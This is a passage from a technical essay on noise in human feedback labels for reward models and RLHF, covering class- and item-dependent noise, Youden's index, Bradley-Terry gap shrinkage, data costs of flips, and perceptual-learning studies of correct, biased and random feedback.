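Low figures call for as much caution as high ones. If HelpSteer's raters had all favoured long responses, a classifier trained on their labels would have learned the same preference, and its predictions would have matched nearly all of those labels. Model-based detection works best for scattered errors, which are hard for a model to learn, and worst for systematic ones. It can also flag a correct label as an error if the item is unusual and most of the data would lead the model to misjudge it.

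Some methods estimate the raters' reliability at the same time. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability that a label is correct from p, the probability that the current model gives to the labelled preference, and η, the share of the rater's labels that are correct.

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

If the model gives a label a probability of only .2 and the rater is right 90% of the time, w is .69 and the label is probably correct. If the rater is right 60% of the time, w is .27. The method then sets each rater's η to the average w of her labels, updates the model, and repeats both steps. Cao and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, but a developer with noisy data cannot count on that. If the model has learned to favour long responses, a rater who does not share that bias will look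 unreliable.

### Error, or a real difference of values

Cao and colleagues also assume that every pair has one true preference, which may not hold for questions of value. Suppose 60% of raters consider a joke acceptable, 40% consider it offensive, and nobody changes their mind. Two random raters would agree 52% of the time, and the agreement formula would give a flip rate of .40, even though no one had made a mistake.

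*PluriHarms* treats such disagreement as worth keeping. It found that predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate than predictions of a consensus, and concluded that judgments of harm depend on people's perspectives as well as on the prompt. Random slips alone could not produce this result, because nobody can predict them. But a rater's habits are predictable whether or not they reflect her values. Some of the gain in accuracy could come from learning that one rater gives higher scores than another, even if both would rank the prompts in the same order.

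Ghafouri and colleagues object that many answers in such datasets don't express a preference. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one as they answer, based on what the wording brings to mind. Of their 44 cases from PRISM, they attribute 25 to raters having no real preference and 14 to raters constructing a preference while answering. For example, a rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54; such a reply can seem balanced or evasive. The classification depends on the researchers' own judgment of whether anyone could reasonably have a preference about the content, so it illustrates their argument but is only weak evidence for it.

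They found that removing inconsistent raters from the *PluriHarms* data changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each rater's scores within every theme for which she had scored at least five prompts. They divided this by the variance of equally large random samples of her scores. They then kept the raters whose ratio was below the median, repeatedly drew five of them, and took the majority verdict with a cut-off of 50 points. The raters they kept had scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the raters they removed.

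This filter measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether she gives the same prompt the same score twice. Her scores may vary because the prompts differ. If five prompts about theft range from trivial to serious, a rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 will look less consistent than one who gives 90 to all five. The filter could therefore remove the raters who best distinguish degrees of harm. It could also favour strict raters, whose scores within a harmful theme bunch together near the top of the scale.

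The 18.6% is hard to verify. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters were counted and 11 when only the less consistent ones were, but it doesn't explain how the percentage follows from these counts, and 17 is not 18.6% of any whole number of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't report how many verdicts changed with a randomly chosen half of the raters, though some would have changed by chance. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Their result shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not that the excluded raters were wrong.

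To separate error from a difference of values, a developer can start by asking raters the same question again, sometimes in different words. A rater whose answer changes between days gives little evidence of a settled view. If her answers are stable, the developer can check whether the item has a correct answer that doesn't depend on values. When it does, as with a sum, at least one of two raters who steadily disagree is wrong. When it doesn't, the developer can replace a vague criterion like "helpful" with more specific ones, such as accuracy and completeness, and see whether the disagreement disappears. If it does, the raters had probably understood the question differently. If it persists, and each rater's answers fit her answers to related questions, a difference of values is the more likely explanation.

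Comparing the raters' rankings of the items can then show whether the raters differ only in their thresholds. If the rankings differ, a single set of labels cannot represent all the raters.

The table lists what a developer may find and the most likely explanation. Real feedback often shows several of these symptoms at once.

| Symptom | Likely kind of noise | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters contradict themselves about equally often on obvious and difficult items | Random noise | Look for fatigue, haste or slips in recording the answers |
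| Raters contradict themselves and each other mainly on close calls | Item-dependent noise from difficulty | Collect more independent votes on those items |
| Experts reverse many more labels on faulty answers than on sound ones, or the other way round | Class-dependent noise | Sort the errors by length, format and topic, in case a feature explains them |
| Raters agree with themselves and each other, but experts or planted faults contradict them on items with a common feature | Systematic error | Compare items that differ only in that feature |
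| Raters are stable and rank items alike, but give different numbers of "yes" answers | Different thresholds | Compare each rater's criterion on the same items |
| Raters are stable but disagree until the developer defines the criterion more precisely | Different readings of the question | Ask raters to explain how they understood it |
| Raters are stable, disagree even under a precise criterion, and no fact settles the matter | Probably none: a difference of values | See whether each rater's answers predict her answers to new items on the same theme |

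## Predicting the effect: when noise moves only the threshold and when it destroys the ranking

In the expert comparison above, raters passed 40% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. If every faulty answer has the same 40% chance of passing and every sound answer has the same 10% chance of being flagged, the developer can predict before training what a learner with unlimited practice will learn from the feedback. Such a learner works out how often each kind of item gets a positive label.

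### Class-dependent noise and Youden's index

Let η be the probability that an item is truly positive (here, faulty), given everything the learner can observe about it. (RE-PO uses the same letter for a rater's reliability.) Of the answers with η = .8, four in five are faulty. The feedback misses a true positive with probability m and falsely marks a negative with probability f. An item can therefore get a positive label in two ways. It may be positive and the feedback catches it, which has probability (1 − m)η, or it may be negative and the feedback marks it anyway, which has probability f(1 − η). Together these give

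P(positive label) = (1 − m)η + f(1 − η) = f + Jη, where J = 1 − m − f

J is Youden's index, the hit rate of the feedback minus its false-alarm rate. It equals the gap between average rewards that Cai and colleagues derived for RLVR. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, credit the index to a 1950 paper by Youden and argue that its sign determines whether RLVR improves or degrades a model.

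As long as J is above 0, answers that are more likely to be faulty are flagged as faulty more often. A learner who ranks answers by how often similar answers are flagged will therefore rank them correctly, however small J is. If J is 0, every answer is flagged with the same probability f, so the learner can't use the labels to tell answers apart. If J is below 0, the ranking reverses. For example, a trainer who swaps the two boxes on his form 60% of the time has m = f = .6 and J = −.2, and a learner who trusts him will rate sound answers as more likely to be faulty than answers that really are faulty.

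When J is positive, noise changes the right cut-off. Suppose both kinds of error are equally bad, so the learner should flag an answer when η exceeds .50. With m = .4 and f = .1, J is .5, and an answer with η = .50 gets a positive label with probability .1 + .5 × .5 = .35. The learner should therefore flag every kind of answer that gets a positive label more than 35% of the time. If she keeps .50 as her cut-off, she flags an answer only when .1 + .5η exceeds .50, that is, when η exceeds .80.

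The judge with sensitivity d′ = 1.99 and criterion c = 0 is right about 84% of answers when half are faulty. Requiring η above .80 raises her criterion to ln(4)/1.99, or .70, and leaves d′ unchanged. Her hit rate falls from .84 to .62 and her false-alarm rate from .16 to .05, so she is right only 79% of the time. Yet her agreement with the feedback rises from 67% to 69%. A learner who tries to match this feedback will therefore adopt the stricter criterion, even though it makes her less accurate.

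The shift can also go the other way. Feedback with m = .1 and f = .4 moves the cut-off to .65, so a learner who keeps a cut-off of .50 flags everything with η above .20. If the feedback misses more than half of the faulty answers, even an answer that is certain to be faulty gets a positive label less than half the time. A learner with a cut-off of .50 then never flags anything, though she may still rank the answers perfectly.

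When m and f are equal, as in random noise, a cut-off of .50 stays at .50, but other cut-offs move. Suppose a missed fault is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the rater should flag any answer with η above .10. If labels flip at random at a rate of .25, the cut-off on the label probability becomes .25 + .5 × .10 = .30. A rater who kept the cut-off at .10 would flag every answer, because no answer has a label probability below .25.

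*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) traces the study of random label flips with a probability below one half to Angluin and Laird (1988), and analyses unequal error rates. It proves that the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its cut-off, and that a cut-off of (1 − m + f)/2 corrects for the noise. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to a wider family of noise, in which some negatives are mixed into the positive examples and some positives into the negative ones, and the probability of a positive noisy label still always rises with η.

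Their paper also gives a formula for the AUC when the evaluator has only feedback labels to test against. Let α be the share of positively labelled items that are truly negative, and β the share of negatively labelled items that are truly positive. Then

AUC against the feedback = (1 − α − β) · AUC + (α + β)/2

Unlike m and f, these shares depend on how common faulty answers are. If half of the answers are faulty, m = .4 and f = .1 give α = .14 and β = .31. A judge with a true AUC of .92 then scores about .73 against the feedback, and one with .76 scores about .64. Both scores are too low, but the better judge still scores higher. An evaluator can compare judges by AUC on noisy labels if the noise is class-dependent and the test is large enough. Comparing them by simple agreement isn't safe, because agreement rose in the example above while accuracy fell. Menon and colleagues show that among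 measures of yes-or-no answers, essentially only the balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate) keeps the same best classifier whatever the values of α and β.

### Comparisons with random flips

The same reasoning applies to preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability σ(r_A − r_B) that a careful rater prefers response A. Suppose that an accident then reverses the label with probability ε, whatever the pair. The label favours A if the rater preferred A and no reversal happened, or if the rater preferred B and one did:

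P(label favours A) = (1 − ε)σ(r_A − r_B) + ε[1 − σ(r_A − r_B)] = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(r_A − r_B)

The probability that a noisy label favors A follows the formula f + Jη, with f = ε and J = 1 − 2ε. If A is better, this probability stays above one half for any ε below one half, so the majority of labels on any single pair still favors A.

The noisy labels make the gap in scores look smaller than it is. Converting the noisy probability back into a score difference with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives the apparent gaps in the table.

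| True gap | Apparent gap, ε = .10 | Apparent gap, ε = .25 | Apparent gap, ε = .40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.40 |

Small score gaps are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, and large ones shrink much more. With ε = .25, no label probability can exceed .75, so no apparent gap can exceed 1.10. RLHF training weighs the scores against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so smaller gaps weaken the push towards better responses.

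Uneven shrinking also makes the gaps inconsistent with each other. Suppose A leads B by 3 and B leads C by 3, so A leads C by 6. With ε = .25, the apparent gaps are 0.98, 0.98 and 1.09, although the first two should add up to the third. No set of three scores fits all the labels, so the fitted model can only approximate them.

The compromise keeps the order if every pair of responses is compared equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then reproduce each response's expected number of wins, and a response with a higher score must have more wins. Suppose each of n responses is compared once with each of the others, and a response would win W of its comparisons on average without flips. With flips, it wins ε(n − 1) + (1 − 2ε)W on average. This number rises with W as long as ε is below one half, so flips don't change the order of the wins or the scores.

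Without such a balanced schedule, noise can change the order even with unlimited data. Suppose raters compare response A, whose true score is 5, only with response X, whose true score is 0. Response B has a true score of 4 and is connected to X only through a chain of responses that score 3, 2 and 1, with raters comparing only neighbors in the chain. With ε = .25, A's lead over X shrinks from 5 to 1.08. B's lead is the sum of four gaps of 1, each of which shrinks to 0.47, so the fitted model gives B a lead of 1.88 over X and ranks it above A.

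Preference datasets for language models are far from balanced, because raters usually see only a few responses to each prompt. A reward model connects different prompts through what it has learned about responses in general. When labels flip at random, the ordinary formula is therefore only approximately right for such data. The approximation is good when ε is small or most gaps are small, because all gaps then shrink by nearly the same factor. Building ε into the formula, if the developer knows it, is one of several ways to correct the training penalty for noise.

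### What the noise costs in data

Even where noise leaves the order intact, the learner needs more labels to find it. The amount of information that one label carries about the gap between two responses is

(slope of the label probability)² / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the label probability and the slope is how fast p changes as the gap grows. The number of labels needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to this quantity. For two nearly equal responses, p is about one half with or without flips, but flips reduce the slope by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The information falls by (1 − 2ε)². With 25% flips, the developer needs 1/.5² = 4 times as many labels, and with 40% flips she needs 1/.2² = 25 times as many.

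Random flips remove more information from clear pairs than from close ones. Without flips, raters nearly always agree on a clear pair, so p(1 − p) is small and even a few votes for the worse option are informative. Random flips make those votes hard to distinguish from flipped labels.

| Flip rate | Labels needed for near-even pairs, compared with no flips | Labels needed for pairs with a gap of 3 |
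|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| .25 | 4 times | 18 times |
| .40 | 25 times | 134 times |
| .45 | 100 times | about 550 times |

By the same calculation, a single answer with η = .50 needs about 3.6 times as many labels when m = .4 and f = .1.

Estimates of the flip rate in HH-RLHF range from 25% to 37%. If all of those errors were random, 100 of its labels on near-even pairs would carry about as much information as 7 to 25 clean labels. Random noise probably does less damage than that, because the estimates also count errors on close calls that the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for. Some of the errors are probably systematic, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce those.

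### A guarantee for preference optimization

Im and Li (2025) proved a related result for DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. Their theorem, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, concerns how often a language model trained on preferences, some of them randomly flipped, would order new pairs wrongly, judged by the true labels.

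The proof assumes a simple task in which every prompt has the same two possible answers, each a single token. One answer is right for half of the prompts and the other for the rest. The model represents each prompt as a vector of fixed length, its embedding, and the embeddings form two equally tight clusters on a sphere, one for each right answer. A number γ measures how tight the clusters are. Training lasts for a limited number of steps, during which the boundary between the two answers hardly moves from its initial direction. The proof tracks only the weights of the model's last layer.

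Under these assumptions, the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly is, with high probability, at most

c · exp[−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))]

where c is a constant and d is the number of dimensions of the embeddings. The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound. It only has to stay below one half by a margin proportional to [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N), where N is the number of training pairs. Solving for N shows that the data needed grow at least as fast as 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²], apart from logarithmic terms. The factor (1 − 2ε)² is the one in the data-cost rule, and γ adds that loosely clustered data need more labels to tolerate the same noise.

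Im and Li also show that the error rises towards 50% in a nearly straight line as ε approaches 0.5. Flipping 60% of labels at random is equivalent to flipping 40% at random and then reversing all of them, so the model's error rate at ε = 0.6 equals its accuracy at ε = 0.4. A smooth curve with this symmetry has zero curvature at ε = 0.5, which makes it nearly straight close to that point.

The conditions of the formal theorem are very strict. The cosine of half the angle between the two clusters must be below one fifth, so the clusters must lie more than 157° apart, almost on opposite sides of the sphere. The tangent of the same half-angle may not exceed √(log N), so both conditions can hold only if N, the number of pairs, is above about e²⁴, or 26 billion. The researchers' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B are far from these conditions. Its embeddings have an average length of about 140, and the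 cluster means are 18.3 apart in the better separated of two datasets. If both figures describe the same kind of embedding, the angle is only about 8°.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for the predicted pattern than for the guarantee. In simulations with 512 dimensions and between 200 and 2,000 samples, accuracy held up to higher flip rates when the clusters were tighter or there were more samples. Im and Li then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements from Anthropic's evaluations, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. One set was about willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties that cannot communicate). The other was about a desire to remove safety precautions, and its cluster means were only 5.1 apart. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate on the first set, while on the second it soon began to fall almost linearly.

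The pattern also held across three models. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had the largest separation on both sets and tolerated noise best, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest separation and did worst. With only two sets of statements, something other than separation may have made one of them easier. But measuring separation takes little compute, and a developer can do it before training to judge how much noise her data can tolerate.

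Im and Li expect the theorem to hold when each sample has its own flip probability, with ε as the average. This can be right if those probabilities are unrelated to the content of the samples, but the average can be badly misleading if they depend on it.

### Item-dependent noise and the order of items

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that if m and f vary from item to item, the formula still holds for each item with its own rates. But each item then has its own line from η to the label probability, so an item on a steep line can have a higher label probability than a better item on a flat line.

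The earlier audit found such a case. Its raters missed 77% of long faulty answers and 3% of short ones, which averaged to 40%. Suppose they also wrongly flag 10% of sound answers of either length. J is then positive for both lengths, at .13 for long answers and .87 for short ones. The table shows how often the raters flag each of the four kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Probability that it is faulty (η) | Probability that the feedback flags it |
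|---|---|---|
| Short, suspicious | .90 | .89 |
| Short, fairly safe | .30 | .36 |
| Long, suspicious | .90 | .21 |
| Long, fairly safe | .30 | .14 |

The feedback ranks answers correctly within each length, but it flags a short answer that is probably sound more often than a long one that is almost certainly faulty. A learner with unlimited practice would learn exactly this ranking. If the four kinds of answer are equally common, ranking by η gives an AUC of .81 and ranking by the feedback gives .66.

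Correcting the cut-off with the average rates makes the learner less accurate here. With the uncorrected cut-off of .50, she flags only the suspicious short answers and is right 60% of the time. Correcting for the average rates of .4 and .1 lowers the cut-off to .35, so she also flags the fairly safe short answers, at .36, and is right only 50% of the time. Separate cut-offs of .16 for long answers and .54 for short ones would make her right 80% of the time, the best possible, but the developer must first discover that length matters.

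Some item-dependent noise does less damage. Suppose the chance of a flip depends on the item but is the same whether the item is truly positive or negative, and is always below one half. An answer with η = .90 and a flip rate of .40 gets a positive label 58% of the time, and one with η = .70 and a flip rate of .05 gets one 68% of the time. The order is reversed, but both probabilities are still above one half. Menon and colleagues prove that noise of this kind never changes which side of .50 an item falls on, so it can spoil a ranking while leaving the best yes-or-no judgments intact. This applies only to a cut-off of .50, and any other cut-off would have to vary with the item's flip rate.

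The proof gives a weaker guarantee when some items are very noisy. If the highest flip rate is .45, a classifier whose error against the feedback is 1 percentage point above that of the best possible classifier can have an error against the true labels up to 10 points above the best possible.

Errors concentrated on close calls do even less damage. Menon and colleagues show that they leave the full ranking intact if the error rates are highest for items with η near .50 and fall towards both ends. If the rates for positives and negatives differ, the miss rate minus the false-marking rate must also not rise as items become more clearly positive. Raters who miss the most blatant faults more often than the subtle ones would violate this condition.

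Even mild noise lowers accuracy when data are limited. In one experiment, researchers took images of handwritten sixes and sevens and removed the ambiguous ones so that a straight boundary could separate the digits perfectly. They then flipped training labels, mostly on images close to the boundary. A simple linear classifier was right on 98.7% of new images with 16% of the labels flipped, 94.5% with 30%, and 82.6% with 39%. Isotron, a method that assumes only that the label probability rises with the classifier's score, reached 87.7% with 39% flipped, so part of the linear classifier's loss of accuracy came from the classifier itself and not from the labels alone.

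For comparisons, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, write item-dependent noise as an extra term in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + δ)

Here δ is the rater's error on that particular pair. Suppose δ depends on length, so that raters judge the longer response as if its score were 1.5 higher. A short response that is better by 1 then appears worse by 0.5, and 62% of the labels favour the long one. Random flips leave inconsistent score gaps, but this bias affects the labels just as truly higher scores for long responses would. The Bradley-Terry model can therefore fit the labels perfectly by giving long responses higher scores, and the developer could not detect the bias from the fit.

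Bukharin and colleagues prove that a developer who estimates an error term δ for each pair can recover the true scores as accurately as from clean data, even when the errors are arbitrary, as long as few pairs have a nonzero δ. The number of wrong labels has to grow more slowly than the dataset. If raters get a fixed share of pairs wrong, as a length bias would cause, the error bound doesn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

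Their experiments with simulated robots illustrate how harmful errors on obvious pairs can be. They labeled pairs using the true reward, flipped the labels on the clearest pairs, and trained a reward model on the result. They then compared a robot trained with that model to one trained on the true reward. In a running task called HalfCheetah, ordinary training reached 94% of the true-reward robot's performance with the fewest flips, 84% with more and 9% with the most. When they instead added noise mainly to close calls, performance fell only from 96% to 79% across three noise levels. They didn't match the number of wrong labels between the two kinds of noise, so the comparison is only suggestive.

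### Learners that memorise or cannot fit the labels

All these predictions assume a learner who estimates how often each kind of item gets a positive label. A large model may instead fit every label separately, including the wrong ones. If similar answers always have the same true label and 25% of the practice labels are randomly flipped, a learner who gives each new answer the label of the most similar practice answer is right 75% of the time, however many practice answers there are. A learner who takes the majority label of the 21 most similar practice answers is right more than 99% of the time.

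A reversed label on an obvious pair carries a large penalty. If training goes on long enough, this encourages a model to memorise the pair as an exception, which lowers the penalty. The harm to the model's judgements of new items depends on how much these exceptions affect its scores for other items. Wang and colleagues' ten reward models had not memorised all their training labels, since their average scores still contradicted about a quarter of them.

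A learner that is too simple can also fail. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that, even when labels are flipped purely at random, a large class of common training penalties can leave a classifier little better than guessing if it scores items by a weighted sum of fixed features. The cause resembles that of the reversed order in the chain of comparisons. The learner can produce scores that fit the true labels but not scores that fit the noisy probabilities, so its best compromise may put items in the wrong order. Random noise is therefore guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the learner is flexible enough to match the noisy probabilities, and this guarantee is of little use if the learner is so flexible that it matches each individual label.

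## Training human raters with correct, biased and random feedback

The predictions so far apply to learners who have unlimited practice and know nothing about the task except what they learn from the labels. People in training see a few hundred or a few thousand items and start with some idea of what to look for. Experiments with simple visual displays show how feedback affects them. The experimenter draws each display and so knows its true label, and d′ and c are easy to calculate from two-choice answers.

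### What correct feedback changes

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, recruited 443 people online and randomly assigned them to practise with or without feedback. On each trial, a grid of 49 letters appeared for half a second, and participants judged whether it contained more Xs or more Os, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The feedback group saw "correct" or "wrong" after each of 330 judgements, and the other group saw only a neutral mark.

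Feedback did not measurably change sensitivity. The average d′ was 1.79 with feedback and 1.80 without, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.02). A Bayesian test favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by 8.9 to 1. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so a small benefit remains possible. Both groups improved with practice at about the same rate.

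Feedback reduced bias slightly. Some people favoured X and others O, so the average bias (c) was close to zero in both groups, and Haddara and Rahnev compared its spread instead. The standard deviation of c was .21 with feedback and .25 without (p = .035). The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was .165 with feedback and .194 without, a difference just short of significance (p = .065). Biases this small have little effect on accuracy. At a d′ of 1.8, a bias of .194 lowers accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points and one of .165 by about 0.3.

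Feedback had a clearer effect on confidence. People with a higher d′ tended to be more confident if they received feedback (r = .27), but the two were unrelated without it (r = .006). Feedback did not help people tell their own correct answers from their mistakes. In a similar task that followed, with red and blue circles and no feedback, the people who had trained with feedback were as biased as the others.

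A second experiment tested whether feedback needs more time to work. Seventy-five people completed 500 trials a day for seven days, and 60 met the criteria for analysis. Their d′ rose over the week, but feedback did not speed this up. The learning curve was slightly steeper without feedback (Cohen's d = 0.30), a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence was 5.8 to 1 against feedback raising d′, but much weaker on whether feedback made any difference at all (1.9 to 1). The group was too small to test for bias.

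Petrov, Dosher and Lu (2006), in *Perceptual learning without feedback in non-stationary contexts*, found that feedback had a larger effect on bias in a task that encourages bias. For nine days, 18 people judged without feedback whether a faint striped patch leaned left or right. The textured background also leaned left or right, and its direction changed every two days. Petrov and colleagues compared these 18 people with 13 people from an earlier experiment who had done the same task with feedback on their errors.

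In both groups d′ about doubled with practice, and it averaged 1.57 without feedback and 1.48 with it. But people without feedback gave the answer that matched the background 64% of the time, and people with feedback did so 57% of the time. Converting the reported averages into a criterion gives a bias towards the background of .51 without feedback and .20 with it. The groups came from separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

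Feedback seems to matter more when the items are hard. In *Augmented Hebbian reweighting* (Liu, Lu and Dosher, 2010), 24 students spent six days judging the tilt of a striped patch hidden in visual noise. A program adjusted the patch's contrast after every answer to hold each student's accuracy at either 65% or 85%, so students who learned could reach the same accuracy with a fainter patch. Six students trained under each combination of accuracy and feedback.

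| Accuracy during training | Feedback | Reduction in the contrast needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Yes | 33.2% |
| 65% | No | 0.7% |
| 85% | Yes | 27.5% |
| 85% | No | 23.2% |

Only the students who trained at 65% without feedback did not improve. The groups were small, and this group's estimate was especially imprecise (0.7 ± 14.0%).

The method also does not separate sensitivity from bias, because a biased student needs more contrast to reach the same accuracy. A growing bias could therefore have hidden some gain in sensitivity. But if d′ is proportional to contrast, the bias would have had to reach about .9 to hide a gain of a third, far more than Petrov and colleagues' participants showed. The result is some evidence that feedback can improve sensitivity to difficult items. It is compatible with Haddara and Rahnev's finding, because their participants were right 75% to 80% of the time and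 may not have needed feedback.

### Random and reversed feedback

Herzog and Fahle published a broader comparison in 1997 using a vernier task, in which observers see two short lines, one above the other, and judge whether the lower one is shifted left or right. Liu, Dosher and Lu (2014) describe the comparison's seven conditions and results in *Modeling trial by trial and block feedback in perceptual learning*.

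| Feedback | What the observers learned about their answers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Whether each answer was right | Yes |
| Partial | Whether the answer was right, on half of the trials | Yes |
| Block | Their true percentage correct after every 80 trials | Yes |
| None | Nothing | None on average |
| False block | A score of about 65%, whatever their true score | No |
| Random | "Right" or "wrong", unrelated to the answer | No |
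| Reversed | "Wrong" for right answers and "right" for wrong ones | No (one observer) |

Without feedback, some people improved as much as those with complete feedback, some fluctuated, and others got worse. Herzog and Fahle measured the percentage of correct answers, so the results don't show whether sensitivity or bias caused these differences.

People given random feedback stopped improving but did not sink to chance. The one observer given reversed feedback varied a great deal from block to block but did not learn to answer the wrong way round. These results are the most surprising, because a learner who relied on the labels alone would end up guessing under random feedback (a Youden's index of 0) and giving the opposite answers under reversed feedback (an index of −1). The observers already knew what left and right meant and could see the lines for themselves. The feedback could interfere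 with their learning, but several hundred trials of it did not replace what they already knew.

### Feedback that is wrong about one kind of item

In 1999, Herzog and Fahle tested feedback that was wrong for only one stimulus, which is harder to notice than feedback that is always wrong. Observers judged whether the lower of two lines was shifted to the left or the right. Left shifts were small, medium or large, and right shifts were medium or large. The feedback was correct for all of these except the small left shift, which it treated as a shift to the right. Most observers could barely see that shift. Liu, Dosher and Lu (2015) later modelled this kind of feedback in *Augmented Hebbian reweighting accounts for accuracy and induced bias in perceptual learning*. In the experiment they modelled, the small left shift appeared on a third of the trials.

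The observers began to answer "right" more often, and their accuracy fell even on the medium and large left shifts, where the feedback was always correct. Accuracy recovered quickly once the feedback on the small shift became correct too. Recovery was weaker when the experimenters switched the feedback off instead. The rapid recovery suggests that the observers had moved their threshold for answering "right" and could still see the lines as well as before.

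Herzog, Ewald and colleagues found in *Reverse feedback induces position and orientation specific changes* that people can develop separate biases for lines of different orientations and for different parts of the visual field. A person may therefore have several thresholds, and a single c calculated from all of her answers would hide the differences between them.

*Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) varied how often the feedback was wrong. Half of the items in each block had a large shift, which participants could always see, and received correct feedback. The other half were harder targets, all shifted to the left, and the feedback reversed the label on either 20% or 80% of them. Each of the four groups had 12 students, who saw either medium or small targets for seven blocks with feedback and then five without.

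| Target | Feedback reversed | First block | Late in feedback | Last block, after feedback ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 20% | 89% | 97% | 93% |
| Medium | 80% | 78% | 48% | 73% |
| Small | 20% | 74% | 78% | 90% |
| Small | 80% | 47% | 24% | 49% |

Accuracy did not fall when 20% of the feedback on the targets was reversed. When 80% was reversed, accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points before recovering. This matches the prediction that feedback misleads a learner about a recognisable kind of item when it is wrong about that kind more than half the time. The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Yang and colleagues measured it at the sixth block, where accuracy was lowest, and each student saw only ten targets per block.

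Accuracy on the large shifts did not change. Yang and colleagues conclude that participants had learned to misclassify the targets rather than moved a general threshold, which would have affected the large shifts too. But moving the threshold could produce the same pattern. The fall in accuracy corresponds to moving it by about 0.8 standard deviations for the medium targets and 0.6 for the small ones. If a large shift lay 3 standard deviations from the threshold, moving the threshold by 0.8 would lower accuracy on it only from 99.9% to 98.6%, a drop that a small experiment could not detect.

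All the targets were shifted to the left, so accuracy on them cannot show whether people had only moved their threshold or could no longer distinguish small shifts. The study did not include equally small shifts to the right for comparison. Accuracy on those would have risen if people had only moved their threshold, but not by enough to make up for the errors on the left if they could no longer distinguish small shifts.

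Aberg and Herzog (2012), in *Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently in perceptual learning*, argue that biased feedback after each trial can change sensitivity, so that people may perceive a left shift as a right one. If sensitivity were reversed, people would answer "right" more often to a left shift than to an equal right shift. Answering "right" to a faint left shift on most trials would not show a reversal, because a change in the threshold for answering "right" has the same effect.

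Aberg and Herzog also report that changes in sensitivity carried over to the next day, whereas changes in the criterion lasted only for the training session. If this holds for raters, a trainer who corrects an overly suspicious rater should check her criterion again the next day. Testing raters directly after bad feedback would include a temporary shift in criterion in the measured damage, while testing them the next day might miss it.

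False scores can lower accuracy even if they contain no information about individual items. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues asked 24 students to estimate how many of their last eight answers were right. One group then received a score that agreed with the estimate, and the other received a score that contradicted it. In the group with contradictory scores, accuracy on the small shifts fell from 98% to 77%, then recovered to 92% after the scores stopped. In the other group, it rose from 94% to 98% while the scores were given.

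The students may have lost confidence in a strategy that worked, although they cannot have learned wrong labels from these scores. All the small shifts were to the left, so a student could do well by answering "left" whenever she was unsure. An unexpectedly low score might have led her to try something else.

### How the reweighting model explains these results

The *augmented Hebbian reweighting model* is a small neural network that accounts for many of these results with one learning rule. Petrov and colleagues applied it to learning with and without feedback, and Liu and colleagues extended it in 2010, 2014 and 2015. A Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between two units when they are active together. The model is "augmented" with two additional inputs, one for feedback and one for correcting bias. Learning in the model changes only how much each piece of visual evidence counts towards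 the decision, not vision itself.

The model first passes the image through 35 channels, each of which responds to lines of a certain orientation and fineness. It then adds up their activity to reach a decision:

u = Σ wᵢaᵢ − w_b·b + noise

Here aᵢ is the activity of channel i and wᵢ is its weight. A positive u leads to the answer "right" and a negative u to "left". The term b is a running average of roughly the last 50 answers, counting "right" as +1 and "left" as −1. If "right" has been more frequent, b is positive and makes the next "right" less likely. The weight w_b sets the strength of this correction.

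After the answer, the model adds the feedback to the evidence:

o = G(u + w_f·F)

F is +1 if the feedback indicates "right", −1 if it indicates "left" and 0 if there is none. The weight w_f sets the influence of the feedback, and G is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and +1. Each weight then changes in proportion to aᵢ(o − ō), where ō is the long-term average of o. If o is above average, the active channels become stronger evidence for "right".

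The table shows o for a faint item that really is tilted to the right, calculated with the settings in Liu and colleagues' 2010 paper. If ō is zero, a positive o moves the weights in the correct direction.

| Evidence u | Answer | o without feedback | o with correct feedback | o with false feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | Right | .24 | .99 | −.98 |
| −0.1 | Left | −.24 | .98 | −.99 |

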